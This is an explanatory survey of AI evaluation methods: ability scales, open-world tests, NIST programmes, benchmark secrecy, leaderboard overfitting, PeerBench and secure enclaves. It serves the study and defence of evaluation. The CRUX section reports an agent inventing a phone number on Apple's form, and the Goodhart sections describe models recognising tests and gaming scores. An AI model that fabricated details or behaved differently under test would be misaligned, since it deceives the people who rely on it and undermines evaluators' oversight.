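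The method can also shorten tests, because a question that almost all models get right, or almost all get wrong, gives little information about any of them. The information from a question is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. An adaptive test chooses each question to suit the latest estimate of the model's ability, so it needs fewer questions and exposes fewer of them. The estimates can also reveal faulty questions. If strong models miss a question more often than weak models do, its answer key may be wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Land and Bikel that uses item response theory to find such errors.

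### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the results of the models tested, so adding new models can change every model's scores. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by directly rating what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five areas of knowledge, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and examples for every level. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of five people.

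A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. It got 62% of those questions right. Adding many more of the hardest ones would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The ratings show what a benchmark requires, whatever its label. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil-service exam used to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. In several tests of reasoning about time, the questions were all of similar difficulty, so the tests could not show where a model starts to fail.

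The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the predictions scored 0.84 on benchmarks that had supplied training data and 0.75 on new ones. A language model trained on the text of the questions predicted equally well on the familiar benchmarks but much worse on the new ones.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later analysis of 21 models, describes two problems. The scales have no upper limit, but no question is rated above 5, and on every scale at least one model has now passed that level. Scores for the best models are therefore extrapolations. The second problem matters more for diagnosis, because the method can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. For example, a model with abilities of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in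 formal science and level 3 in natural science, because it lacks natural science. But the failure lowers its formal science score and doesn't count towards its natural science score. Supplying the missing facts in a second version of the question, as the chemists did, would reveal the real cause.

### Tests in realistic conditions

Short questions with known answers are cheap to repeat, but they leave out much of what people use AI for. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what AI can do. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on. They can be too low because an AI agent may get stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, and because nobody can afford a large budget for each of several hundred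 tasks. The paper recommends adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past irrelevant obstacles, and experts read the record of what it did.

Their project, CRUX, began by asking an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, post a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent could not find login details it had already received.

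The record also showed behaviour that a pass mark would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. That would be an example of Goodhart's law within a single task. Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

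The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on building and submitting the app, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Setup took eight hours of work. Because there was only one full attempt, the result shows that the agent can do the task but not how reliably. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. A hundred attempts would give a much better estimate for about $2,500 in building costs, but would also send a hundred pointless apps to Apple's reviewers. Nobody could repeat the test exactly next year either, because Apple's process and the information online will have changed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot rank models, and value them mainly as early warnings.

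A long task can still supply ideas for a repeatable test. After seeing the agent invent a phone number, an evaluator could write 200 short forms that each ask for a detail the agent doesn't have, then count how often the agent asks for help and how often it makes something up.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined fixed and realistic tests in its pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and effects of AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, each designed to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. In model testing, NIST gave the applications a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for a barbecue recipe for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules.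 In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes and then filled in a questionnaire.

The three methods produced different results. NIST (2025) reports example scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. A meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing but 2.80 in field testing, while a television application scored 2.29 and 4.29. The field scores include users' opinions, which model testing doesn't collect, but the ratings by NIST's annotators alone show the same pattern (6.30 and 3.56 for the meal planner, 2.29 and 3.58 for the television application). Testing with fixed prompts alone would have overstated the meal planner's problems in ordinary use and understated the television application's.

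This realism required a lot of human judgement. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741. NIST can send the same prompts to every application, but red teamers and ordinary users never have the same conversation twice. NIST warns against comparing the example scores of different applications. An interview published by AFCEA, a professional association, describes ARIA as a research programme that NIST did not design for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar tests.

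### The measurement trap

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, doubt that better tests can solve the underlying problem. They argue that, because of Goodhart's law, a new benchmark is useful only until developers and models adapt to it. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. They add that AI models can learn to perform for a test without anyone telling them to.

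A model's parameters do not normally change during a test, so the claim that models absorb the lessons of a test while taking it overstates how directly they adapt. Models usually adapt in later training, which requires the developer to have the questions or similar ones. An evaluator can keep the questions secret and replace them, but secrecy helps less against a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

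One reply to the objection is that many changing measures are harder to target than one. A developer can easily learn the quirks of a single test. If ten tests have different quirks, a trick that works on one will not help with the others, and the easiest way to raise all ten scores may be to improve the model. Gasser and colleagues partly agree. They recommend replacing one overall score with several "mutually constraining" measures and setting an expiry date for every major evaluation framework.

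Using several tests helps less if they share the same faults. If each of *k* tests has an error of variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average error is *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*). With ten tests, the variance is 0.1*σ*² if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.55*σ*² if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more tests can never bring it below 0.5*σ*². The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that shared faults are a real danger, because benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly whatever their subject. A developer that learned how to get high marks from the grader might raise its scores on all of them at once. Evaluators should therefore vary the method of testing as well as the questions.

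Changing the tests may also mean that this year's scores are not comparable with last year's. Evaluators can reduce this problem by carrying over some secret questions of known difficulty and using them to put both tests on one scale.

Gasser and colleagues also want regulators to rely less on fixed targets and more on regular reviews of who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Such reviews would still need measurements, but they could reveal when a measure has stopped working. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, and scores that rise while results in real use do not. The chemists could check for the last sign by comparing models' scores on their test each year with how much the same models help in a working laboratory.

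## Keeping test questions secret while publishing the method

### Public, private and mixed tests

Hiding a benchmark's questions stops developers from training on them, but also stops outsiders from checking them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content but publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the formula that turns marks into a score. The design is the definition of the ability the benchmark targets and the evidence that scores reflect it. The chemists from the earlier example would publish what they mean by skill with reaction rates and how they validated their test, but keep the 500 questions secret.

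The example to follow is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need stricter secrecy. Students forget most of an exam, but when a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can log every question, so a single run can expose the whole test.

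Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes nearly all its prompts, answers and scoring code, which makes its results easy to check but also makes it easy to train AI models on its questions. At the other extreme is SEAL, a set of rankings for which the data company Scale AI keeps the questions secret. Truong and colleagues warn that the training data Scale AI supplies to clients could resemble the tests.

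They also use economic theory to argue for secrecy. A developer that doesn't know how a benchmark weights its parts has a reason to improve on all of them. But they also cite results against it. In one, secrecy backfires because the evaluator doesn't know what the people being tested believe about the test. Developers could also pool their results to work out what a fixed secret test contains. None of these economic models used data on AI developers, so they show what could happen but not how often.

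The paper lists the scoring rule as content, which it says should be secret, but elsewhere includes scoring methods in the public design. Publishing the scoring code seems better, because errors like the one that made a common harness reject correct MATH solutions are much easier to find in code that anyone can read.

### What secrecy costs

FutureHouse could report wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. In a private test, the same errors might remain for years. The choice of questions can also be unfair in ways that outsiders cannot see. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that each solve half of all tasks of some kind. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will look far better. They argue that Humanity's Last Exam has a milder version of this bias, because its organisers kept only questions that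 five particular models had failed. A new model no better than those five would probably outscore them. Publishing the selection rule at least lets readers allow for this.

Secrecy also means that everyone has to trust whoever holds the questions, who could pass them to a favoured developer or drop ones that make a client look bad. Some people therefore prefer full openness, and would deal with contamination by constantly adding questions. But developers can train on a new question once it is published, so even this approach depends on keeping each question secret until its first use.

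One remedy is to show outsiders a random sample. Suppose the chemists' answer key is wrong on 25 of the 500 questions. Experts who check 50 questions at random have about a 93% chance of finding at least one error. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the answers are wrong.

Cryptographic hashes help stop the keeper from improving the sample before revealing it. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and the only practical way to recover the text from the string is to guess the text and check. The keeper publishes a hash of every question and answer before testing begins, and a public lottery then picks the 50 to reveal. Anyone can hash those 50 and compare the results with the published hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them.

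An outside panel can check a secret test by reading all of it. Wohnig and colleagues suggest drawing members from several institutions in rotation and publishing a summary of topics and difficulty with each test. But every extra reader could leak the questions. Publishing questions after they are retired avoids that risk and lets everyone check them, but people will already have relied on the scores by the time errors are found, so whoever maintains the test needs a procedure for correcting old results.

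### Ways to protect the questions

**Split sets.** An evaluator can divide questions into sets for different uses. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions, does this. Entrants see the test items without the answers. Kaggle uses some of the hidden answers for a public leaderboard during the competition and the rest to choose the winner. In one competition on photo quality, the leaderboard used 3,600 items and the final ranking used 8,400. The chemists could similarly reserve some questions for occasional checks only.

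**Continual replacement.** If the chemists replace 100 of their 500 questions every quarter, a developer that logged the whole test three months ago will recognise 400 of the current questions, and one that logged it a year ago will recognise 100. Replacement works slowly unless the evaluator adds many new questions each time. It can also go wrong if each new batch is designed to defeat the best current models. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when researchers alternate between training models and collecting examples that defeat them.

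The chemists could write a question template that gives a reaction's rate at one temperature and asks for its rate at another. A program could then fill in new numbers and calculate the answer each time, so a memorised answer wouldn't help. But a developer that works out the template can generate thousands of practice questions from it, so templates protect better against recall than against tuning.

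A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random string that the keeper puts in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on one of the files, because nobody could guess the rest. Failure to complete it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, because someone may have copied them without the marker, or the model may have learned the questions but not the string.

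The test's own text can serve the same purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) some solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test with their answers, in one case copying the original's misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 9% for a DeepSeek model. Counting every reproduced question as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of those questions anyway, but the method also misses any question that a model has memorized but rewords.

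Hiding only the marking tests may not be enough either. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an AI agent carries out tasks on a computer, and hidden tests check the results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier Kimi model. When asked separately to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions never mention them. Vocal ranges also appear in textbooks, so this match is weak evidence. The rise from one task to nine is stronger evidence, though another AI model did the counting.

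**Hashed answers.** *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with hashes of the answers. The purpose is to test models on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, without publishing a guide to them. Experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor then sends each expert the other experts' questions, collects hashes of their answers and keeps only the questions on which enough hashes match. The auditor never sees an answer in plain text. Anyone with a model can then hash its answers and count the matches.

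This requires short answers with only one correct form, since a different spelling produces a different hash. The answers must also be hard to guess, or an attacker can hash plausible answers until one matches. Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. But if the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, 100 cores could try them all in under two hours. A language model that ranks the candidates by plausibility would shorten the search further.

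Hashmarks hide answers from the public better than they stop developers from training on the test. The questions are public, so a developer can hire experts to answer them and train a model on those answers. A developer that runs the test itself can also misreport its score, as Bricman acknowledges. The paper describes the protocol but does not report a trial of it.

### How reported scores wear out a secret test

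A secret test gradually loses its value even if nobody reads the questions, because each reported score reveals a little about the answers. For example, someone who knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 randomly filled answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes/no questions and get a score for each.

1. Random sheets average 500 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 16. By luck, a typical sheet is about 13 answers above or below 500.
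2. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500. A sheet with 487 correct answers becomes one with 513. The 100 sheets now average about 51.3% correct.
3. For each question, the person takes the majority vote of the 100 sheets. Each vote is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the small advantages add up, and the majority is right about 60% of the time.

The person has gained ten points without any ability, and would still score 50% on new questions. Submitting only the best of the 100 random sheets would have given about 54%. For *k* sheets and *n* questions, the combined score is roughly Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 69% with 400 sheets and 79% with 1,000.

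Blum and Hardt's version of this attack discards the sheets that score below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here. They prove that the attack still works if the evaluator rounds scores, as long as the rounding error is at most about 1/√*n*. For 1,000 questions that is about 3 points, so reporting whole percentages would not stop it.

Kaggle entrants submit lists of answers, whereas an AI developer submits a model and may never see the questions. The attack still works, because the developer can submit a program that converts the text of each question into an arbitrary yes or no, using a different rule for each submission. The last program takes the majority vote of the earlier rules. Few developers would do anything so crude, but one that tests 100 small changes to its model and keeps those that raised the score is also selecting partly for luck.

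This is a problem for diagnostic tests because subscores reveal more than a single total. If the evaluator splits the 1,000 questions into ten fields of 100 and reports a score for each, the same 100 random sheets yield about 79% instead of 60%. An evaluator should therefore publish detailed profiles rarely, ideally once per released model.

### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt propose a rule that reveals much less. The evaluator records each entrant's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed margin *η*, the evaluator reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old best score, so the entrant learns only that the new version was not clearly better. Random answer sheets soon stop revealing anything new, because each improvement makes the next one less likely.

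Blum and Hardt measure error as the gap between the reported best score and the true performance of the best submission so far. With a well-chosen margin, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). When the evaluator reports every score almost exactly, as Kaggle does, the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 on a 1,000-question test raises the Ladder's bound by about 12%, but makes √(*k*/*n*) ten times larger. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can get the worst-case error below the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*).

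These expressions describe how error grows, but the actual guarantee is very loose for tests of ordinary size. For 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the full formula bounds the error at about 33 points with 95% probability, even with the best choice of margin. Lowering that bound to 5 points would take nearly 300,000 questions.

Simulations gave more encouraging results. Blum and Hardt ran the random-sheet attack on 4,000 items and found that the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would explain for the best random sheet. In the 1,000-question example, that would mean a score of about 54% instead of 60%. They used a version of the Ladder that calculates the margin for each submission, as one standard error of the difference between that submission and the old best. Suppose two versions of a model get different results on 50 of the chemists' 500 questions. The margin is then about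 seven questions, so the new version must answer at least 29 of the 50 correctly, a net gain of eight, to get a new score.

The rule also seems to do honest entrants little harm. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from the photo competition, and only a few places in the top ten changed. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result doesn't show that the Ladder reduces it.

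Later work improved the guarantee by adding randomness. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the error from the order of 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many questions instead of 8. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a more general method, which answers queries about a secret set only through a differentially private algorithm. Such an algorithm's output hardly changes when any one item in the data changes, usually because the algorithm adds random noise. For leaderboards, Google Research recommends the Ladder, which it says is more accurate.

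The evaluator should count submissions by company, including versions under code names, because the Ladder is weaker against an entrant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Questions with several answer options are harder to exploit than yes/no questions, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). For important decisions, the evaluator should use a reserve set. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on items that have never contributed to a reported score. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and turning the used one into a development set after each round.

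It is unclear how much damage reported scores do in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest a reason: people who use the leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following something like the Ladder. But Kaggle decides winners on the final set, so competitors gain nothing by inflating their public scores. An AI company that advertises its place on a leaderboard has more to gain, so the Kaggle results may understate the damage.

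### An open-source audit system

In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) describe their reusable system for auditing named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text. The system grew out of a one-off audit that took several months and covered variants of only one model.

A developer selects a model from the public library Hugging Face or uploads its own as a package. The system runs the model on a protected dataset, which the developer never sees, then combines the raw results into a dated report. The first test checks whether a model recognises names common in one language as reliably as names from another. The report compares models but does not recommend one, because the right choice depends on the use.

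Chadda and colleagues want real failures to become new tests. For example, Facebook's moderation system failed to flag Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili propaganda by the terrorist group al-Shabaab. Chadda and colleagues, who had no access to the system, suspect that it failed to recognise names. An auditor could collect posts the system should have caught, add them as a protected dataset and test every later model on them. Reporting only totals prevents developers from fixing only those posts, but Chadda and colleagues accept that it may also hide exactly where a model fails.

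Nobody has shown that the system works at scale. The paper reports one language test on three models, plus a test of how well six image classifiers work on blurred or otherwise damaged pictures. These tests show that the software can handle different kinds of model, but none came from a developer trying to cheat.

Such a developer could use the reported totals to tune its model, since the paper describes no limit on repeat submissions. An uploaded package is a program, so it could also send out the protected data if the operator let it connect to the internet. Developers may write tests too, so one could add an easy test and advertise the result. An operator could prevent much of this by isolating the uploaded models, applying the Ladder and having outsiders approve new tests.

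### PeerBench

PeerBench, designed by Wohnig and colleagues, divides the keeper's power among many people. Contributors write tests, reviewers rate them, and developers register models for testing. A central server coordinates the work and publishes the results. Contributors and reviewers register with credentials such as an institutional email address and put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.

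A contributor submits a set of questions and a scoring program, and the system records a hash of both. The server then has every registered model answer the questions once. The contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores. At least three randomly assigned reviewers see small random portions of the test as images, which are harder to copy than text. They check those portions against the hash, rerun the scoring and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. When a new test arrives, the server retires an existing one, choosing tests with zero weight first and then the oldest. It publishes the retired test in full, with the models' answers and the reviews.

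A model's overall score is a weighted average of its scores on the live tests. The weight of each test is

*w* = max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *ρ*/100))

where *q* is the average rating and *ρ* is the contributor's reputation. A contributor's reputation is the sum of the ratings of all their tests, plus bonuses for proven expertise. A test with a rating of 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 therefore has a weight of 1.35. Reputation can make up for poor quality. A test with a rating of 0 from someone with a reputation of 200 has a weight of 0.6, almost as much as the 0.7 for a test with a rating of 1 from someone with no reputation. Because ratings add up, a contributor can reach 200 by submitting many mediocre tests. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as open to change.

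A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the consensus, so it rewards agreement even when the consensus is wrong. Reviewers can see the ratings others have already given a test, so a lazy reviewer can build a good reputation by copying them. Colluding reviewers can do more harm, because a large enough group determines the consensus.

The hash stops a contributor from changing a test after seeing the results, but not from trying out questions beforehand. Someone who wants to help one model could privately put 1,000 questions to it and its rivals, then submit the 100 on which it most outperformed the others. Wohnig and colleagues expect to catch such tests because their scores would disagree with those from other contributors' tests. An honest test of an unusual ability would disagree too, so the check could penalise tests that add something new.

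The PeerBench paper describes a trade-off in when to test models. The fairest method is to test all models at the same moment on new questions and then discard the questions. But this makes developers wait for the next test date, uses up questions quickly and makes scores from different dates hard to compare. The alternative is to test each model as soon as its developer asks, but the developer may already have seen the live questions when PeerBench tested its previous model. The design allows both methods, though the prototype favours immediate testing. New models therefore get a preliminary score, which becomes reliable only when all the questions that were live when they arrived have been retired.

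PeerBench has a public prototype, but the paper reports no results from it, so the reputation system has yet to be tested against people with money at stake. Its backers also have commercial interests. Forest AI's *AI Validation Infrastructure* lists PeerBench among the products of a company that also sells private test data and validation software to businesses. Two of the company's executives co-wrote the paper.

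Moving the records onto a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, would reduce the need to trust the central server. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes this after a pilot with only a few questions. The ledger can prove when a contributor committed to a question and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the contributor had already shown the question to a developer.

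Even if every contributor and reviewer is honest, a model's developer can read each PeerBench question the first time it is used, because PeerBench sends its questions to a service the developer controls. Chadda and colleagues avoid this by having the developer hand over the model, but the developer of a valuable commercial model may well refuse.

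## Running a secret test on a secret model

If an evaluator sends secret questions through a developer's interface, the developer can see them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would then hold a copy of the model's weights, or trained parameters. A thief might be able to steal the weights from the evaluator even if they couldn't steal them from the developer. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

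*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, which exists when each side needs something the other wants to hide. The developer's needs are less obvious than the evaluator's, because its model can answer the chemists' questions without the developer reading them. But the developer wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to agreed limits and isn't, for example, using the answers to copy the model. The simplest way to check is to monitor what the evaluator sends, which reveals the questions.

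Evaluators may also want to keep their scoring method secret. If a developer knows that a test of a content filter counts only the share of harmful messages caught, it can score 100% with a filter that flags every message.

### Who has to trust whom

Some developers offer customers who use their interfaces "zero data retention", a promise not to store what they send. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether this covers outside evaluations, and that an evaluator may have no way to verify it. They also know of no cryptographic method that would prove an interface isn't keeping logs. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from commercial interfaces. This protects the fully private questions, but it means that the proprietary models people most want to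 compare aren't tested on them.

**Downloaded open weights.** If a developer has published its model's weights, the evaluator can run the model on its own computers and the developer never learns the questions. The evaluator also knows exactly which version it has tested. This is the best arrangement when available, but developers of proprietary models won't agree to it.

The developer can give its model, and the evaluator its test, to a neutral testbed where a third party runs the test. Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulties, because developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to agree that the third party was unbiased. A testbed that held several leading models would also be an attractive target for thieves.

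**A secure enclave** is a processor that encrypts its memory and lets outsiders verify which software it runs. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can copy the model | Whom each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The evaluator trusts the developer's promise |
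| Open weights | Evaluator | Anyone | Neither has to trust the other |
| Neutral testbed | Evaluator and testbed | Developer and testbed | Both trust the testbed |
| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Developer | Both trust the chip makers, the cloud company and the software |

Evaluators could also work at the developer's offices. Tlaie and Farrell (*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, 2025) prefer this but consider it infeasible for now. This arrangement would protect the model's weights better than it would protect the test questions, because the developer would still own the computers.

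### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has long run a neutral testbed for face recognition. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. Some of the software does verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and the rest does identification, searching a database for a person's photograph. NIST called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test until it split the work into two programmes with new names.

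Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers send encrypted, compiled software, so NIST can run it without receiving readable source code. NIST promises not to share the software without permission, and to use it only for the agreed test and for correcting errors in earlier results.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains how NIST protects the photographs. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it processes. The software also may not contact a server or use anything except main memory without permission. If it tries, NIST stops all of the developer's tests, deletes its reports and may make the violation public. Before the real test, NIST runs the software on some validation images and checks that the output matches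 what the developer got, so a poor result is unlikely to come from a faulty installation.

Each developer may submit software to a given track once every four months, partly to slow down tuning to the test data. At three submissions a year, the attack with 100 random answer sheets would take 33 years. Developers also need an organisational email address and a substantial web presence, which makes it harder to enter under several names.

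NIST publishes every result with the organisation's name, and a developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. So a developer can't test many versions in secret and reveal only the best, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. The rule has a small gap, because software that crashes or runs too slowly may not get a published score.

The tests have measured progress and specific weaknesses. FedScoop reports that the most accurate identification software failed to find a match in 0.2% of searches in 2018, compared with at least 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. The main database for the 2018 test held 26.6 million photographs.

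A year later, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, reported how errors varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from police files, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings, so a private evaluator could hardly have obtained them.

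The rate of false positives, in which software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, the rate was highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, and some very accurate identification algorithms had no detectable differences between groups. A single accuracy score would have hidden these patterns, and a study of one product could not have shown that some developers had avoided the problem. Grother and colleagues also published more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each algorithm.

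By 2022, 296 developers had submitted 814 verification algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. Their motive was probably commercial. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* says a NIST evaluation is expected or explicitly required for many public and private contracts. NIST paused the tests in August 2025 for a system upgrade, but was again publishing results for new entrants by March 2026.

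A good score on NIST's photographs doesn't guarantee similar accuracy elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* objects that the tests search up to 12 million faces, while some real systems search hundreds of millions. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a billion comparisons, a search of 12 million faces would produce a false match about 1.2% of the time, and a search of 300 million about 26% of the time. The tested software also may not be a product on sale. Grother and colleagues tested prototypes, and they advise anyone who operates a face recognition system to measure its accuracy on their own images.

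### AITE, a testbed for AI models

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed for a wider range of AI models. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two tracks. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data.

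AITE began with three tasks and the results of one model. In each task, the model receives text and one or more images, and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of test items, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores; lower scores are better.

| Task | Items | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an electrical measurement shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
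| Judge whether software has correctly identified genetic variants | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Judge whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted sum of two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Two of these scores are worse than a model could get without looking at the images. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026) requires the model to give a probability for each of the three possible states. If it always answered one third for each, its squared errors on an image of a single dot would be (2/3)², (1/3)² and (1/3)², which average 0.22. The tested model's 0.27 may reflect overconfidence more than an inability to tell the states apart, since a model that was always certain and right 60% of the time would also score about 0.27.

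The genetics result is stranger because the model did reliably worse than a coin toss, which would give an average error rate of 0.5. The model may have misunderstood the prompt, or something may be wrong with the test, but outsiders can't inspect the images to find out. These are only trial results, for an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". NIST planned to begin the evaluation period in August 2026, but its results page lists no other model.

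The road map has four phases and no dates after the launch. In the first phase, NIST will accept a very limited number of tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders. In the second, it will add a small number more to broaden the range of tasks, and in the third, a large number. The fourth phase is continued growth, with the eventual aim of having hundreds of tests. The pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations want to take part.

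AITE still has to attract developers of proprietary models. An open-source model doesn't need a neutral testbed to protect it, so the first results don't show whether those developers would trust NIST with their weights. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises to protect models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. But the road map lists adequate security for such data as a feature of the finished system, so it is unclear how much protection exists now. Participation is voluntary, and AITE doesn't yet have the link to contracts that gave face recognition companies a reason to enter.

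### How a secure enclave works

A company that rents out computers can in principle read whatever its customers process on them. It could also run software other than what a customer requested and send back false results. Trask and colleagues describe how an enclave guards against both.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who physically examined the memory would find only encrypted data.

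Proving which software is running is called attestation. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it, up to the program that will run the test. These hashes are called measurements. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and a random number the user has just supplied, which shows that the report is new. The user checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. If both checks pass, the user encrypts the data with a key from the report, so that only this enclave can read it.

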